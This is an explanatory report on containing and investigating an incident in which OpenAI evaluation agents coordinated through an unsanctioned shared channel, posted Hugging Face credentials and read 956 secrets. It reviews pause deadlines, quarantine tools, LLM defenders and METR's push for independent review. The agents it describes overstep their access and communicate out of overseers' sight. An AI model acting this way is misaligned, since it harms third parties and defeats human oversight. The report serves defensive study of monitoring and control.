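*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives some support to the broad division. It puts containment first, then "threat neutralization", then recovery. It allows a system to survive during containment, so responders can pause agents instead of deleting them, which also preserves the agents' work.

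The last step requires testing whether one sandbox can still send information to another. The failed requests of July 6 were consistent with OpenAI having closed the old route to the internet, but they did not show whether sandboxes could still communicate with each other. Responders could give an agent in one sandbox a random number and ask an agent in a second sandbox to find it, with both free to try any method. If the second agent reports the correct number, the evaluation is not ready to restart.

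Investigators need more than the agents' messages afterward. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agents' tools, and give investigators access on request. Without a record of the old cache's permissions, for example, an investigator might know what agents wrote but not why they were able to write it.

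### Deadlines and stop tools

OpenAI has since set a deadline for the first step. The most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so a pause could take an hour.

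The July 19 alert came from a different monitoring tool, but the same deadlines would have stopped the runs by 13:03, which was 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

The effect the rule would have had on June 27 is less clear. The alert was correct, so under the rule staff should have had to pause the run, but they might still have dismissed the alert as a false positive. The deadline will work only if staff treat unsanctioned communication as a reason to stop. OpenAI is drawing up a list of triggers that includes unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs.

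Staff also need a quick way to stop the right agents. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond. OpenAI had not finished either one when it published its August report.

Halting agents by model or by task can miss some that use the channel. The main set of transcripts METR used contained 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which had interacted with the July board. Halting only the research model would have left the other 122 running. Halting ExploitGym would have stopped both groups, but not the agents that used the first board in May while working on unrelated training tasks. An operator would do better to halt every agent that can reach the shared medium, which requires an up-to-date interaction graph.

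Thirty minutes can also be too long. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials on the board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of files from one of the company's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attack can move faster than a manual response if it adapts as it spreads, and that it may have no central command server to shut down. Several research groups have therefore proposed automating part of the response.

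### Quarantining agents and what they have affected

Some proposals deal with one agent at a time. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a monitoring program marks a suspect agent as under review, and a coordinator compares this with other alerts and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If it does, orchestrators stop giving the agent tasks. *AIR* (2026) describes software that checks after each step whether an agent has caused an incident. If it has, the agent follows a prepared response and abandons its task, and the software helps it write a rule against similar plans.

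Neither step would be enough once others have read a message. An agent that no longer receives tasks might also keep reading a package cache.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which agents in a group read which data. When an alert identifies bad data, the software uses this record to find every agent the data has affected. It can then pause all of those agents, which the researchers call full quarantine, or block only certain permissions.

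To make the selective cut, the software treats the running system as a graph and scores each possible block by how much healthy work it would interrupt. It then looks for the set of blocks with the lowest total score that leaves no path from an affected agent to a protected action. A block counts only if it can take effect in time, which under the default settings means the action must be more than 450 milliseconds away.

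One test used a smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a corrupted schedule to an assistant that answered questions and controlled a lamp, while an independent agent ran two other devices. The table gives average results when the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work:

| Response | Lamp commands based on bad data | Answers based on bad data | Independent agent's commands |
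|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Selective cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule at this point achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, rejecting it kept all 45 answers correct, while Airlock kept only 9 correct. After the late alert, stopping the affected team worked as well as full quarantine. The selective cut let the assistant keep talking, but its answers were still based on the corrupted schedule, as Zhan and colleagues had chosen not to protect answers.

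The selective cut was more useful in tests where bad data had spread widely among agents with other work to do, preserving 46 percentage points more healthy work than full quarantine. Across 1,832 test runs and 161 runs in a physical smart home, Airlock stopped every harmful action after the alert in the main tests.

Zhan and colleagues present the July incident as an example of the problem, but their design, Airlock, assumes that every message and outside action passes through its own software and that agents do not adapt to evade it. Those conditions did not hold in July. OpenAI's agents were communicating through a service that nobody had listed as a channel, and by July 19 they controlled a machine underneath it. Airlock could help an operator contain a bad instruction on a sanctioned channel, but the tests do not show that it could contain agents that open their own channels.

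*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes disciplining agents in a shared economy partly by taking their deposits and suspending their payments. This proposal is more ambitious but has less evidence behind it. The paper illustrates it with a design-level case study of a system that has its own crypto token, and Ruan works for the foundation developing that system. Taking deposits would not have worked on OpenAI's evaluation agents, which had none.

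### Automated defenders

Another option is to let a language model decide when to block an attack. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tests a system in which an alert prompts a model to examine a limited set of network records. The model must then file a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software checks the report and carries out the requested action only if it is on a list of permitted actions. A confused model therefore cannot invent a new kind of response, though it could still block the wrong address.

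The researchers planned 36 runs of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. In half of them, the model provider rejected the request before any investigation began. In the other 18, the defender blocked the attack 13 times, filed an unusable report four times, and decided not to act once. The successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt and limited the attack to one infected machine. Whenever the defender failed to block it, the attack infected seven machines and stole four files.

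That is far quicker than a 30-minute deadline, but success depended heavily on the model. In six runs each, GPT-5.2 succeeded six times, Claude 3.5 Haiku five times, and GPT-4o mini twice. Even GPT-5.2's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%, because a defender that failed that often would still succeed in all six runs about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

All 18 runs used the same attack, and none contained only harmless activity, so Barbieri and colleagues could not measure how often the defender would block legitimate work. The tests also excluded attackers who plant misleading text in the records that the model reads. Barbieri and colleagues warn that a block can disrupt services that many users share. In OpenAI's case, the address to block would have been Artifactory itself, which other research workloads needed. For now, it seems safer for software to use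 this speed to pause suspicious agents and call a person than to block a service permanently.

### METR's case for independent investigations

Even after a successful shutdown, it remains unclear why the agents behaved as they did and whether the repairs address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions.

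Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the planned fixes would remove it. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see what changes.

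METR's August investigation fell well short of this because the team could not run the research model or assess whether the July 20 shutdown had worked. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of METR's report objected to OpenAI's editorial control, and one saw no good reason to keep the model from the company's own researchers permanently. Cutting off access to the model made sense while agents were still active, but afterward investigators could study a copy on machines with no connection to any other system.

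Anthropic's experience supports the case for outside review. Its first search for incidents covered 141,006 evaluation sessions, but according to Raftari, the search left out some sessions and missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January. After examining the omitted sessions, Anthropic disclosed that incident in September and brought in METR to investigate. An outside reviewer could have asked at the start for proof that the search was complete.

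METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations about a day after the first repair, so a full investigation would have delayed them considerably. In the meantime, a company could resume safer work and keep the evaluation that caused the trouble switched off, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym after July 20.
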